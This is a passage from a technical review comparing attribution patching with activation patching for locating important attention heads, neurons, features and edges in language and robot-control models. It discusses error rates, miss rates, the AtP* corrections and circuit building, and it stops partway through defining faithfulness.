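Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared the exact and estimated effects of features in Pythia-70M's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, using 30 subject-verb agreement prompts. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early layers of the residual stream. Averaging the gradient at ten points between the two activations (integrated gradients) significantly improved the estimates for these components.

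Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were generally accurate for both features and error terms, with exceptions at the same early locations. The size rule does not predict this similarity, because a feature's activation is a single number while an error term is a full-length vector. The estimates may be less accurate in the first MLP layer because few features are active there, about 5 per token on average compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP layers. Changing one of five active features can change a large share of the layer's output.

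In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found almost perfect agreement between the two methods for residual stream features on 50 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, with mean absolute errors of 0.00005 and 0.0007 in log probability. They did not test the early layers, where Marks and colleagues had found underestimates.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.753 that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured for the whole residual stream of the same model. Replacing a single feature usually changes the stream only slightly, so the later layers respond almost linearly, whereas replacing the whole stream changes all the features at once. The estimates for all the features and the error term sum exactly to the estimate for the whole stream. Even if each estimate is nearly right, the sum for a large group of features can be badly wrong, because none of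 the estimates includes the interactions between features.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), which uses attribution patching to score sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, reports looser agreement. The correlation with activation patching was 0.838 overall but above 0.95 within the top 5% of features. This suggests that most of the disagreement was among less important features, which would matter little for a shortlist of the most important ones. However, if the top 5% were chosen by their attribution patching scores, the higher correlation would not account for important features that attribution patching scored too low.

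### How far size predicts agreement

A component's size is a better guide to agreement when it is measured by how far the patch moves the activation rather than by how many numbers the component contains. Even a single head's activation can change a lot. In Zhang and Wang's IOI tests on GPT-2 Small, one head had an exact effect of 0.765 but an estimate of 0.174, which ranked it 7th by exact effect and 27th by estimate. They report that attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large clean activations, because swapping the names changes these activations the most.

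The error also depends on how nonlinear the computation is between the patched point and the output. A small change to an activation can cause a large error if it crosses a sharp bend in an activation function, and a larger change may cause little error if the later computation is nearly linear. Nanda expected the estimate to work best near the end of the network, where fewer nonlinear steps remain, and the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found in early layers are consistent with this. But depth doesn't reliably predict the error either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that in the robot-control model π0.5, the estimates for most changes to the instruction were reasonably good in early layers and increasingly too small in later ones.

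Whole-layer outputs and the residual stream often have the worst agreement, but they also take the fewest forward passes to measure exactly. GPT-2 Large has 36 MLP layers, so measuring every MLP output at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 540 forward passes. There is little reason to rely on estimates with a correlation of 0.006 when the exact effects take so few passes to measure. Attribution patching is more useful for heads at individual positions, neurons after the activation function and sparse features, which are far more numerous and whose estimates usually agree better with the exact effects. Edges are also too numerous to patch exhaustively in most models, but the docstring results suggest that their estimated effect sizes need checking.

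## Comparisons across models and tasks

Agreement between attribution patching and activation patching varies widely across experiments, even for one type of component. Most of the evidence comes from attention heads, in models of very different sizes. The task and how the researcher corrupts the prompt predict attribution patching's error better than model size does.

### Fourteen pairs of model and task

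Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, covering fourteen combinations of model and task. The table gives the top-5 relative error of the uncorrected estimates, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model | Parameters | IOI | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
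| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | – | – | 60.8% |

For scale, suppose the five largest effects are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, and the smallest is 0. Estimating zero for all five would give an average error of 5, which is 50% of the range. By that standard, the errors on factual completion are about as large as if attribution patching had assigned zero to all the most important heads. Estimates for the typical head are much better, and Zhang and Wang's median errors for attention heads were 4% to 7%.

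The five models' errors range from 15% to 22% on IOI and from 42% to 69% on factual completion. The task alone accounts for about 75% of the variance in the fourteen errors, while the errors are almost uncorrelated with model size (0.02, using log parameter count). In Gemma 2, the only family in the table with two sizes, the factual completion error is 52% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one.

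Errors vary most across models on the greater-than task, but the lowest one, for Gemma-2-2B, is doubtful. The task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokenizer splits these numbers into several. Zhang and Wang cite this as their reason for omitting most of their other methods for this model and task. Without Gemma-2-2B, the greater-than errors range from 20% to 44%.

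Zhang and Wang expected Pythia-410M to have especially large errors on IOI because their theory predicted strong curvature there. Its error of 22.3% was the highest of the five models on IOI, but half of the fourteen model-task pairs had larger errors.

### The part played by the corrupted prompt

The tasks also differ in how their prompts were corrupted, so differences in results between tasks may partly reflect the corruption. Zhang and Wang swapped names for IOI, but for the other two tasks they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", position 3 is in the opening words, whether counting starts at zero or one. The start year stays intact, so the heads with the largest effects may not be the ones that compare years. In a factual prompt, the random token may replace part of the subject in one sentence and a minor word in the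 next.

Zhang and Wang also ran three of the pairs with two other corruptions, one using zeros and the other using values from an unrelated prompt. The table gives the median relative error.

| Model and task | Zeros | Values from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 13.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 19.2% | 17.0% |

Factual completion still has the largest error in each column, which suggests that the choice of corruption does not fully explain the difference between tasks. But this result comes from one factual pair in one model, and a median gives little information about the few heads with the largest effects.

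The choice of corruption alone can change the error considerably. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% with random tokens, 16.1% with values from another prompt and 18.3% with zeros. The error measured with one corruption therefore does not reliably predict the error with another, even for the same model and type of component.

The evidence on model size is less settled than the fourteen pairs suggest. For whole attention layers on IOI, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found lower correlations in the larger GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2 models. The errors Zhang and Wang report for single heads on IOI show no similar loss of agreement in larger models, but their models come from different families, so other differences between the models could hide an effect of size.

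### Large errors with a good ranking

Zhang and Wang also report Kendall correlations for seven of the pairs, and top-k overlaps for nine.

| Model and task | Top-5 relative error | Kendall correlation | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 0.650 | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 0.568 | 87.6% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 0.409 | 77.6% | 86.2% |
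| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 0.350 | 81.6% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 0.582 | 74.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 0.687 | 69.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 0.719 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | – | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7% | – | 31.3% | 29.8% |

The top-5 overlap falls almost steadily as the error rises, but the Kendall correlation does not. Of the seven model-task pairs with a Kendall correlation, Gemma-2-2B on factual completion has both the largest error and the highest correlation. Its correlation of 0.719 means that attribution patching puts 86% of all pairs of heads in the right order. For Pythia-410M on IOI, which has a much smaller error, it orders 68% of them correctly.

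One reason is that the Kendall correlation mostly reflects heads outside the top five. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, which form 21,528 pairs, and fewer than 5% of those pairs include a top-five head.

Another reason is that the Kendall correlation compares effects averaged over all prompts, while the overlaps must have been calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Two lists of five can overlap only in steps of 20%, so a single comparison could not give 47.3%. On a typical factual prompt, the estimate finds fewer than half of Gemma-2-2B's five most important heads, although it ranks heads well by their average importance over 55 prompts.

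The NDCG for the top five heads, which also uses the averaged effects, supports this explanation. It is 1.000 for this pair, which means that every head in the estimated top five belonged there. Zhang and Wang's NDCG values should be treated with some caution, however, because two of their figures for GPT-2 Small on IOI cannot both describe the same rankings. The top-ten NDCG is also 1.000, but they report elsewhere that the averaged lists share only 80% of their top ten heads.

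The type of corruption may also help explain why rank correlations are lower on IOI. A name swap probably leaves most heads with effects close to zero, so small errors can easily change their order. A random token may disturb many more heads and give even minor ones effects large enough to rank.

On Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching's estimates look adequate for ranking heads by their importance to factual completion in general, but not for explaining how the model completes a particular sentence.

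### The 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B

Agreement is among the best for the largest model in these comparisons. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, studied how language models complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. Each prompt uses words in place of the letters and gives three solved examples before the question. To corrupt a prompt, they replaced some of its words at random, which destroyed the pattern.

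For each head in Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers averaged its output at the last token over all the clean prompts, then patched this average into the corrupted prompts. They used the probability of the right answer as the output score and compared the results with attribution patching on the same prompts.

| Measure of agreement | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.983 | 0 |
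| Spearman correlation | 0.60 | 0 |
| Top-20 overlap | 95% | 0.4% |
| Top-50 overlap | 90% | 1.0% |
| Top-150 overlap | 91% | 2.9% |

These figures are compatible because the Pearson correlation and the overlaps depend on the most important heads, while the Spearman correlation depends mainly on the 4,970 heads outside the top 150. If the estimate had picked out exactly the right 150 heads but ordered the rest randomly, the Spearman correlation would have been only about 0.09. A value of 0.60 therefore means the estimate also contains a good deal of information about the less important heads.

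Pinier and colleagues interpret the Pearson correlation as showing that the effects closely agree in size, but Pearson correlation ignores scale. The slope or the average error would show whether the sizes agree.

The top-5 overlap was 46% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual completion, but the contrast with the 70B model does not show that patching effects are easier to estimate in larger models. Averaging over prompts probably helped in the 70B model, because errors on individual prompts can cancel. Patching only the last token may have helped too, because it cannot change what the model computes at earlier tokens and so leaves fewer routes for nonlinear effects to build up.

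After this check, Pinier and colleagues used only attribution patching on 16 other Llama, Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They acknowledge that validating the method in one model does not show that it is equally accurate in the others.

Another of their experiments gives indirect support. They disabled heads in order of estimated effect and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling heads at random. Averaged over the first 30% of heads disabled, the estimated order lowered accuracy more than the random order in all 17 models. With 12.5% of heads disabled, accuracy was on average 43 percentage points lower than with random selection. In every model, the estimates therefore identified heads that matter, but this test cannot detect important heads that the estimates ranked too low.

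### Two robot-control models

The largest difference between models comes from robotics. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi applied both methods to the robot-control models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Each has an action module trained to predict how to change random noise into a sequence of movements. The output score was the squared difference between this prediction and the correct one for a recorded demonstration, so a lower score is better.

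The data came from 10,000 moments in recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks. To corrupt an instruction, Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects not in the scene, or deleted the text. They patched the attention block's output in the action module's layers and compared the estimates with exact effects for some of those layers.

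| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates track both the size and the order of the exact effects. For π0.5, neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

The worst errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the exact effects were negative and much larger, between −0.05 and −0.35. The negative sign is more plausible because restoring an activation from the correct instruction should bring the prediction closer to the demonstration.

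The squared score cannot explain this mismatch. If the patch changed the prediction by a vector d and the rest of the network were perfectly linear, attribution patching would give the correct linear part of the change in the score but leave out the squared length of d. That term is never negative, so the exact effect could not be lower than the estimate. In these four layers it was much lower, so the cause must lie inside the network or in the calculation of the gradient. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect triggered only by changes of direction.

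Reversed directions do not fully explain the poor agreement, because excluding them barely changed the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251, but this is weak evidence of better agreement. The published p-values imply that the first figure is based on about 63 points and the second on about 54, where each point is one layer with one kind of edit. With so few points, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, however. If the points are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation in π0.5 runs only from about −0.16 to 0.33.

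Instructions reach the action module differently in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the action module shares its attention layers with the model that processes the text and images, while in GR00T N1.7 it has separate attention layers that take that model's output. This difference might affect how nonlinearly the models respond to an instruction, but they differ in many other respects, so comparing the two cannot isolate its effect.

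Both results are limited because Wulff and Cangelosi used attribution patching to decide which layers to patch exactly. The comparison could have missed layers with a small estimate but a large exact effect. Choosing layers with large estimates can also raise a correlation by spreading the points further apart. The p-values imply about 98 points, which would correspond to 14 of the 32 layers in GR00T N1.7's action module if each had seven kinds of edit. Patching all 32 on a few hundred examples would have shown whether the high correlation holds throughout the module.

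### Poor agreement from faulty code

A low correlation may also come from an error in the code that calculates the gradient. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports such a case. The study measured exact effects for all 1,600 attention heads of a model in ten decisions, all about a single note, by replacing each head's output with its average value.

The original code cut the gradient at every layer, so each estimate covered only the head's direct path to the output and left out its influence on later attention layers, much like direct logit attribution. The estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects over all heads and 0.47 over heads with effects above the noise level. The 20 heads with the largest estimates had only 48% of the combined effect of the true top 20. Fixing the code appears to have raised the correlation over all heads to 0.84.

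Without the repair, this would have looked like an ordinary failure of the first-order approximation. A coding error might also explain the π0.5 results, where many of the estimates were far too small, as they would be if part of the gradient were missing. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but the correlations alone cannot rule it out.

A simple test can distinguish the two explanations. The researcher moves the activation 1% of the way towards its value in the other run, instead of replacing it completely. The score changes almost linearly over such a short distance, so the exact effect should be close to 1% of the attribution patching estimate. If the two values don't match, the code or the numerical precision is probably at fault. If they match but the estimate fails for the full patch, the cause is curvature.

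### Which comparisons researchers publish

Some studies report a consistency check that can look like a validation. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used attribution patching to find the attention heads that drive sparse features for spatial relations, such as "above" or "in front of". They calculated the estimates with the gradient from the clean run, then with the gradient from the corrupted run, and found that the top heads were largely the same. The two lists of top three heads share two heads in two of the three examples they show, and one head in the other.

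They did not compare either list with activation patching, and agreement between the two gradients is not a substitute for that comparison. Suppose the output score is a sigmoid of one activation, which moves from −6 to 6. The slope is about 0.0025 at both ends, so both gradients give an estimate of about 0.03. The exact effect is 0.995, more than 30 times larger. Disagreement between the two estimates for a single component is more informative, because it shows that the score does not change linearly with that component's activation.

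*Weight Patching* (2026) compares a gradient estimate with exact measurements and reports an overlap of roughly 66% to 68%. It replaces a model's weights instead of its activations, so the overlap is weak evidence of how well attribution patching would do on the same models.

The published comparisons are also a biased sample. Researchers are most likely to check attribution patching when they intend to rely on it, as Pinier and colleagues did before applying it to 16 more models. If the two methods disagree, researchers can switch to activation patching and may never report the disagreement. Brief validations in appendices therefore probably make attribution patching look more reliable than it generally is.

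Researchers who propose an improvement have the opposite incentive, since a correction looks more useful where the original estimates are poor. Zhang and Wang, who propose a correction, chose some of their pairs because they expected particular levels of error. The average over their fourteen pairs is therefore not an estimate of the average error in practice, though this selection does not make the individual measurements wrong. The results for π0.5 and the faulty code in *Characterize Then Distill* are useful partly because researchers chose to publish these failures.

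Because of these biases, a small check on the model, task and corruption in question is more informative than a high correlation from another study. Such a check is often practical for attention heads. Patching all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B on ten prompt pairs takes 2,080 forward passes, and the same test on Llama-3.1-70B takes 51,200. If that is too many, the researcher can test a random sample of heads, as long as it includes heads with low estimates.

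## How often important components are missed

When a researcher measures the exact effect of each component on a shortlist, each false alarm takes one forward pass to rule out. A missed component is more serious because the researcher never measures it and so sees no sign of the error.

Finding a missed component can take far more computation than ruling out a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues, who made the first systematic study of misses, gave Pythia-12B a prompt about the country Barcelona is in, which has seven tokens including a start-of-text marker. The model has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons, so counting each neuron separately at each position gives about 5.2 million components. If a shortlist of 1,000 contained 900 false alarms, ruling them out would take 900 forward passes, or 0.02% of an exhaustive sweep. Finding one important neuron that was not on the shortlist could take millions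 of forward passes.

False alarms still matter when the researcher can make only a fixed number of measurements, because components with inflated estimates can displace important ones from the list to be measured. They also matter to anyone who publishes an estimated ranking without checking it.

### The benchmark

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked two sets of components separately. The attention set contains the query, key, value and output of every head at every token position. The neuron set contains every MLP neuron's output at every position, after the activation function. They ran five tests, three on a single prompt pair and two on a larger set of pairs.

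| Test | Clean prompt | Source of the replacement activations | Prompt pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona", then "Country:" | The same prompt with "Beijing" | 1 | Neurons |
| IOI, one pair | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" | The same prompt with "Ashley" as the giver | 1 | Attention |
| Random text | A sentence fragment about a festival | An unrelated fragment about rules | 1 | Both |
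| IOI, many pairs | The IOI sentence with two of six names | The same sentence with a third name added | 120 | Attention |
| "A" or "an" | A request for an object such as a boat | The same request for an object such as an apple | 100 | Neurons |

The tests had to be small because the benchmark requires computing the exact effect of every component. In Pythia-12B, the single IOI pair has 86,400 attention components, four for each of 1,440 heads at each of 15 positions. Two thirds of them come before "Ashley", the first word that differs between the prompts, so their activations are the same in both runs and their exact and estimated effects are all zero.

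For the K components with the largest exact effects, the cost of verified recall in forward passes is:

cost(K) = cost of the estimates + lowest place in the estimated ranking held by any of the true top K

This measure is for comparing methods in hindsight. A researcher who doesn't already know the exact effects can't tell when they have found all of the top K components, so they need another reason to stop measuring, such as the statistical test that Kramár and colleagues propose for the components left unmeasured.

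### Four other ways to search

The study compared attribution patching with four methods that use no gradients. The simplest, which the paper calls iterative, applies activation patching to components in random order. Finding all nine of the largest effects this way takes 90% of a full sweep on average, because the last of nine randomly placed components is usually near the end. For the tests with many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues improved on this by repeatedly measuring every remaining component on one more pair and then fully measuring the most promising ones.

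Subsampling patches a large random group of components in each run. Every component has the same small probability p of joining the group, either 1% or 3% in these tests. The estimate for one component is a difference between two averages:

estimate = mean effect of the groups that include it − mean effect of the groups that leave it out

If effects added up, this estimate would equal the exact effect on average. If pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others, which is a reason to keep the groups small. The estimate is also noisy, because with p at 1%, a group drawn from 86,400 components has about 860 members. Each component's effect is therefore mixed with hundreds of others, and separating them takes many runs.

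The blocks method divides the components into fixed groups of 2 to 250, patches each group once, and then checks individual components, starting with those in the groups that had the largest joint effects. With groups of 20, the method runs 4,320 forward passes on the single IOI pair before it checks any individual component.

The hierarchical method avoids much of this by putting groups inside larger groups and splitting the most promising ones into three. If only one of N components had any effect, splitting into B parts at each level would find it in about B × log_B N passes. That number is smallest when B is about 2.7, so three is the best whole number, and finding one component among 86,400 would take about 30 passes. In real models, however, many components have effects, some positive and some negative, and a group whose members have effects of +5 and −5 appears to have no effect.

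Kramár and colleagues tested these methods under generous conditions. For each test, they tried several settings, such as different group sizes, with five random seeds each, and kept the setting that needed the least compute. A researcher couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the compute needed requires the exact effects. Attribution patching has no settings to tune, and it still clearly outperformed all four methods. It also did better on the summary measure, which compares each method's compute with that of a perfect ordering. The paper gives the compute figures only in plots, so the order of the methods is easier to read than the size of the gaps.

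Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on random text than on the city and IOI pairs, which is tentative evidence that it doesn't require a task in which the two prompts differ in only one respect. It also did well on the sets of 120 and 100 pairs. Subsampling does relatively better in those tests because each random group can use a different prompt pair, whereas measuring one component exactly takes a forward pass for every pair.

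These results are for noising. When Kramár and colleagues tried denoising on the 120 IOI pairs, their improved version of attribution patching ranked components notably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Changing the output score made less difference than switching to denoising. Good results in this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about the many studies that use denoising.

### Misses caused by saturated attention

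Many of the misses in Pythia-12B were queries and keys whose patches changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if a saturated softmax had left the gradient close to zero. Patching a head's value or output doesn't change that head's own attention weights, so those components avoid this problem.

The repair, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix, computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Suppose a patched query lowers an attention weight from 0.998 to 0.269, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight. Ordinary attribution patching predicts the weight will fall by 0.017, which gives an effect of −0.03. The QK fix uses the actual fall of 0.729, which gives an effect of −1.46.

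Keys are harder to correct because changing one key can change how every later position attends. But when the match between a query and one key changes, the attention weights on all the other positions keep the same proportions. The new weight on the patched key therefore determines the others, and the QK fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. For attention components on the city prompt, this fix accounted for most of the reduction in misses. The evidence is a plot of exact ranks against estimated ranks, with no count of misses before and after the fix.

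### Misses caused by cancelling paths

A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that use its output. Suppose its direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for an exact total of 1. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate of the total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the exact value, and the component could be missed. If it underestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate is 1.9, which at worst leads to an unnecessary activation patching run.

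GradDrop addresses this by computing a separate estimate for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking the gradient through that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 10. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the estimate at 0.1. The total is 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component no longer ranks near the bottom.

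Kramár and colleagues checked the cancellation explanation on three Pythia-12B neurons, the worst misses on the city prompt that GradDrop corrected. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, which gives 10 in the example above. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for all neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect. If cancellation caused that miss too, the opposing paths must both have run through later layers, and GradDrop can also separate such paths.

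GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results can nearly halve this. For the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, the full version takes about as much compute as 72 forward passes. That is a lot for someone who could find the ten largest effects with a few dozen measurements without it, but little if it saves thousands of measurements when looking for smaller effects. The relative-cost summary gives short lists as much weight as long ones, so GradDrop often looks worse there even though it prevents misses.

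Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP*, the version with both repairs, for single prompt pairs. For many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and unmodified attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts and matters less after averaging.

Later tests of AtP* are hard to interpret. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that AtP* lowered the median error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before the activation function. But they wrote their own version, and they describe GradDrop differently from the original, as suppressing gradients from components that move into a different region of their activation function. They also patched head outputs, while the original QK fix changes the estimates for queries and keys.

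Zhang and colleagues compared AtP* with the ordinary estimates for choosing which neurons to measure exactly in Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, the total error relative to the total size of the effects was 1.286% with AtP* and 1.292% without it. The differences on factual completion and subject-verb agreement were about as small, and AtP* took roughly a second longer per layer. But thousands of unmeasured neurons contribute to this error, so it is a poor test of whether AtP* found a few important neurons that the ordinary estimates missed.

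### A few misses account for much of the cost

Kramár and colleagues concluded that the components AtP* misses are a small minority, based on the number of measurements needed for 90% recall on the city and IOI pairs in Pythia-12B. Suppose 95 of the 100 most important components are among the first 150 in the estimated ranking, and the other five are scattered below that, with the last at 20,000th. Finding 90 of the 100 takes at most 150 measurements, but finding all of them takes 20,000.

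The attention heads of GPT-2 Small show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads by their average absolute effect over 50 IOI prompts and compared the exact and estimated lists at four lengths.

| Length of both lists | Overlap | Heads missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 20% |
| 15 | 93% | 1 | 7% |
| 20 | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| 26 | 96% | 1 | 4% |

Head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate, so it is missed at all four list lengths (10, 15, 20 and 26). It must be the only head missed at 15, 20 and 26. The other head missed at length 10 was missed narrowly, since the estimate ranks it between 11th and 15th.

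Adding a 27th head to the shortlist would bring in L4H11 and complete the true top 26. Finding those 26 heads therefore takes 27 exact measurements, one more than a perfect ordering would need. Finding only the top seven also takes 27 measurements, nearly four times the seven needed with a perfect ordering.

A researcher who trusted a shortlist of 20 would find the heads that write the answer but miss L4H11, one of the heads that help the model work out which name is repeated. Their explanation of how the model does the task would therefore be incomplete. Zhang and Wang describe L4H11 as a head that detects repeated words, but in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, it is a "previous token" head, which attends from each token to the one before. Later heads use its output to recognise that a name has already appeared, and this information eventually reaches the name movers.

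### Miss rates on other tasks

Misses are more common on the greater-than task. Zhang and Wang compared equally long lists of heads on 200 prompts, and their overlaps convert to these miss rates:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 29.9% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 24.0% | 36.6% | 50.2% |

The figure for GPT-2 Small's top five comes from an overlap of 70.1%. The paper's broader comparison of models gives overlaps up to two percentage points lower for the same tests. Even the highest miss rates here are much lower than chance, because 20 heads picked at random would miss 86% of the top 20 in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Pythia-410M.

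On this task the miss rate rises as the lists get longer, while on IOI it falls. One possible reason is that the heads around 10th to 20th place have similar exact effects, so small errors are enough to change which ones make the list. If so, missing those heads would do little harm, but we can't tell from the overlaps alone whether this is the reason.

The greater-than figures are also averages of results from separate prompts, whereas the IOI figures compare two lists that were averaged over prompts first. As on factual completion, the estimate does much better when the lists are averaged first. For GPT-2 Small on greater-than, the ranking score for the averaged top five is perfect, which implies a miss rate of zero, compared with about 30% on a typical prompt.

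Zhang and Wang report top-five overlaps for nine pairs of model and task. From these overlaps, we can calculate that attribution patching misses between 12% and 69% of the top five components on a typical prompt, depending on the pair. The averaged top-20 lists from Llama-3.1-70B give a miss rate of only 5%.

### Longer shortlists

All of these rates are for shortlists no longer than the list of important heads. Researchers can usually measure more components than that, and they then miss far fewer important ones. Zhang and colleagues tested three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. When they measured the 256 or so neurons with the largest estimates in a layer, they found nearly all of the ten with the largest exact effects. They describe the recall as "nearly perfect" on all three tasks but don't give a number.

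A shortlist of 256 neurons covers 1.8% of the layer, so a random shortlist would find only 1.8% of the top ten on average. The estimates are clearly informative, but this test is easier than the ones for attention heads because an important neuron could rank 200th by estimate and still count as found. The top ten are also ranked only within their own layer, so they may not be the most important neurons in the model.

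The same study includes an IOI comparison on the 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B. Measuring the heads with the largest estimates missed 0.8% of the top ten. When Zhang and colleagues instead measured the heads whose estimates they predicted would be furthest off, the miss rate rose to 3.0%, even though the average error fell by 11%. Choosing heads this way can leave out an important head with a moderately accurate estimate in favor of an unimportant one with a worse estimate.

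### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Four of these results show how different the measurements are.

| Components | Important list | Shortlist | Lists compared | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 Small, IOI | 20 | 20 | Averages over prompts | 5% |
| Heads of GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 5 | 5 | Each prompt separately | 29.9% |
| Heads of Qwen3-8B, IOI | 10 | Longer than 10 | Each prompt separately | 0.8% |
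| Neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, three tasks | 10 | About 256 | Each prompt separately | Close to 0 |

The four rates average about 9%, but that average doesn't describe any situation a researcher would face. The two GPT-2 Small rates differ in task, corruption, list length and averaging, so the gap between 5% and 29.9% can't be attributed to any one of these. The two lowest rates come from the two longest shortlists, so they don't show that attribution patching works better in newer models. Weighting the studies by number of prompts wouldn't help, because the study with the most prompts would largely determine the result.

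The rates also can't be combined with the results from Pythia, because Kramár and colleagues report how far down the ranking a researcher has to go, not how many components a shortlist of a given length would miss. Converting one into the other requires the complete exact and estimated rankings, not just the compute curves. A jump in compute shows that at least one important component ranked far too low, but not how many others rank above it.

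### The measurement that is missing

No study has measured a miss rate for large models over many tasks at a fixed effect threshold. Kramár and colleagues measured exact effects for complete sets of components, but only in one model family and on five small tests. Zhang and Wang covered more families, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, but only three tasks. The Llama-3.1-70B comparison used a much larger model but only one type of task. All three studies defined important components by rank.

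On a typical greater-than prompt, attribution patching misses about ten of GPT-2 Small's top 20 heads, and it isn't clear whether those ten matter. A threshold would resolve this uncertainty. If a head counted as important only when patching it changed the score by at least 5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, heads with negligible effects would be excluded, and the threshold would have a similar meaning across tasks.

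Zhang and Wang may be able to work out threshold miss rates for the smaller models without new experiments, because they already had to calculate the exact effects of all heads to rank them. For Llama-3.1-70B, patching each of the 5,120 heads at all positions together, on 50 prompt pairs for each of 20 tasks, would take 5.1 million forward passes. At one pass per second, that would take 59 days, though running prompts in batches would shorten it considerably.

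Missed neurons are harder to detect. Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million neurons at every token position, so computing all their exact effects is impractical for more than a few short prompts. Random sampling is unlikely to find the rare large effects. If the shortlist omitted ten important neurons at one position, a random sample of 10,000 neurons from that position would have only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

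## Circuits built from estimated and exact scores

Researchers often rank components to build a circuit, a subset of a model's components or edges that they propose is sufficient for a behaviour. They can therefore also compare attribution patching with activation patching by building one circuit from the estimated effects and another from the exact effects, then testing which preserves the behaviour better. More accurate scores usually help, but they don't guarantee a better circuit, because a circuit's performance depends on how its edges interact.

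### From a list of scores to a circuit

Most of these studies score edges, the connections between components. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them because each head and MLP receives the output of every earlier one. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

Building and testing a circuit takes four steps:

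1. Score every edge, by EAP or by activation patching, and average over many prompt pairs.
2. Keep the n edges with the largest scores.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Compare the resulting output score with the full model's.

The usual measure for the last step is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

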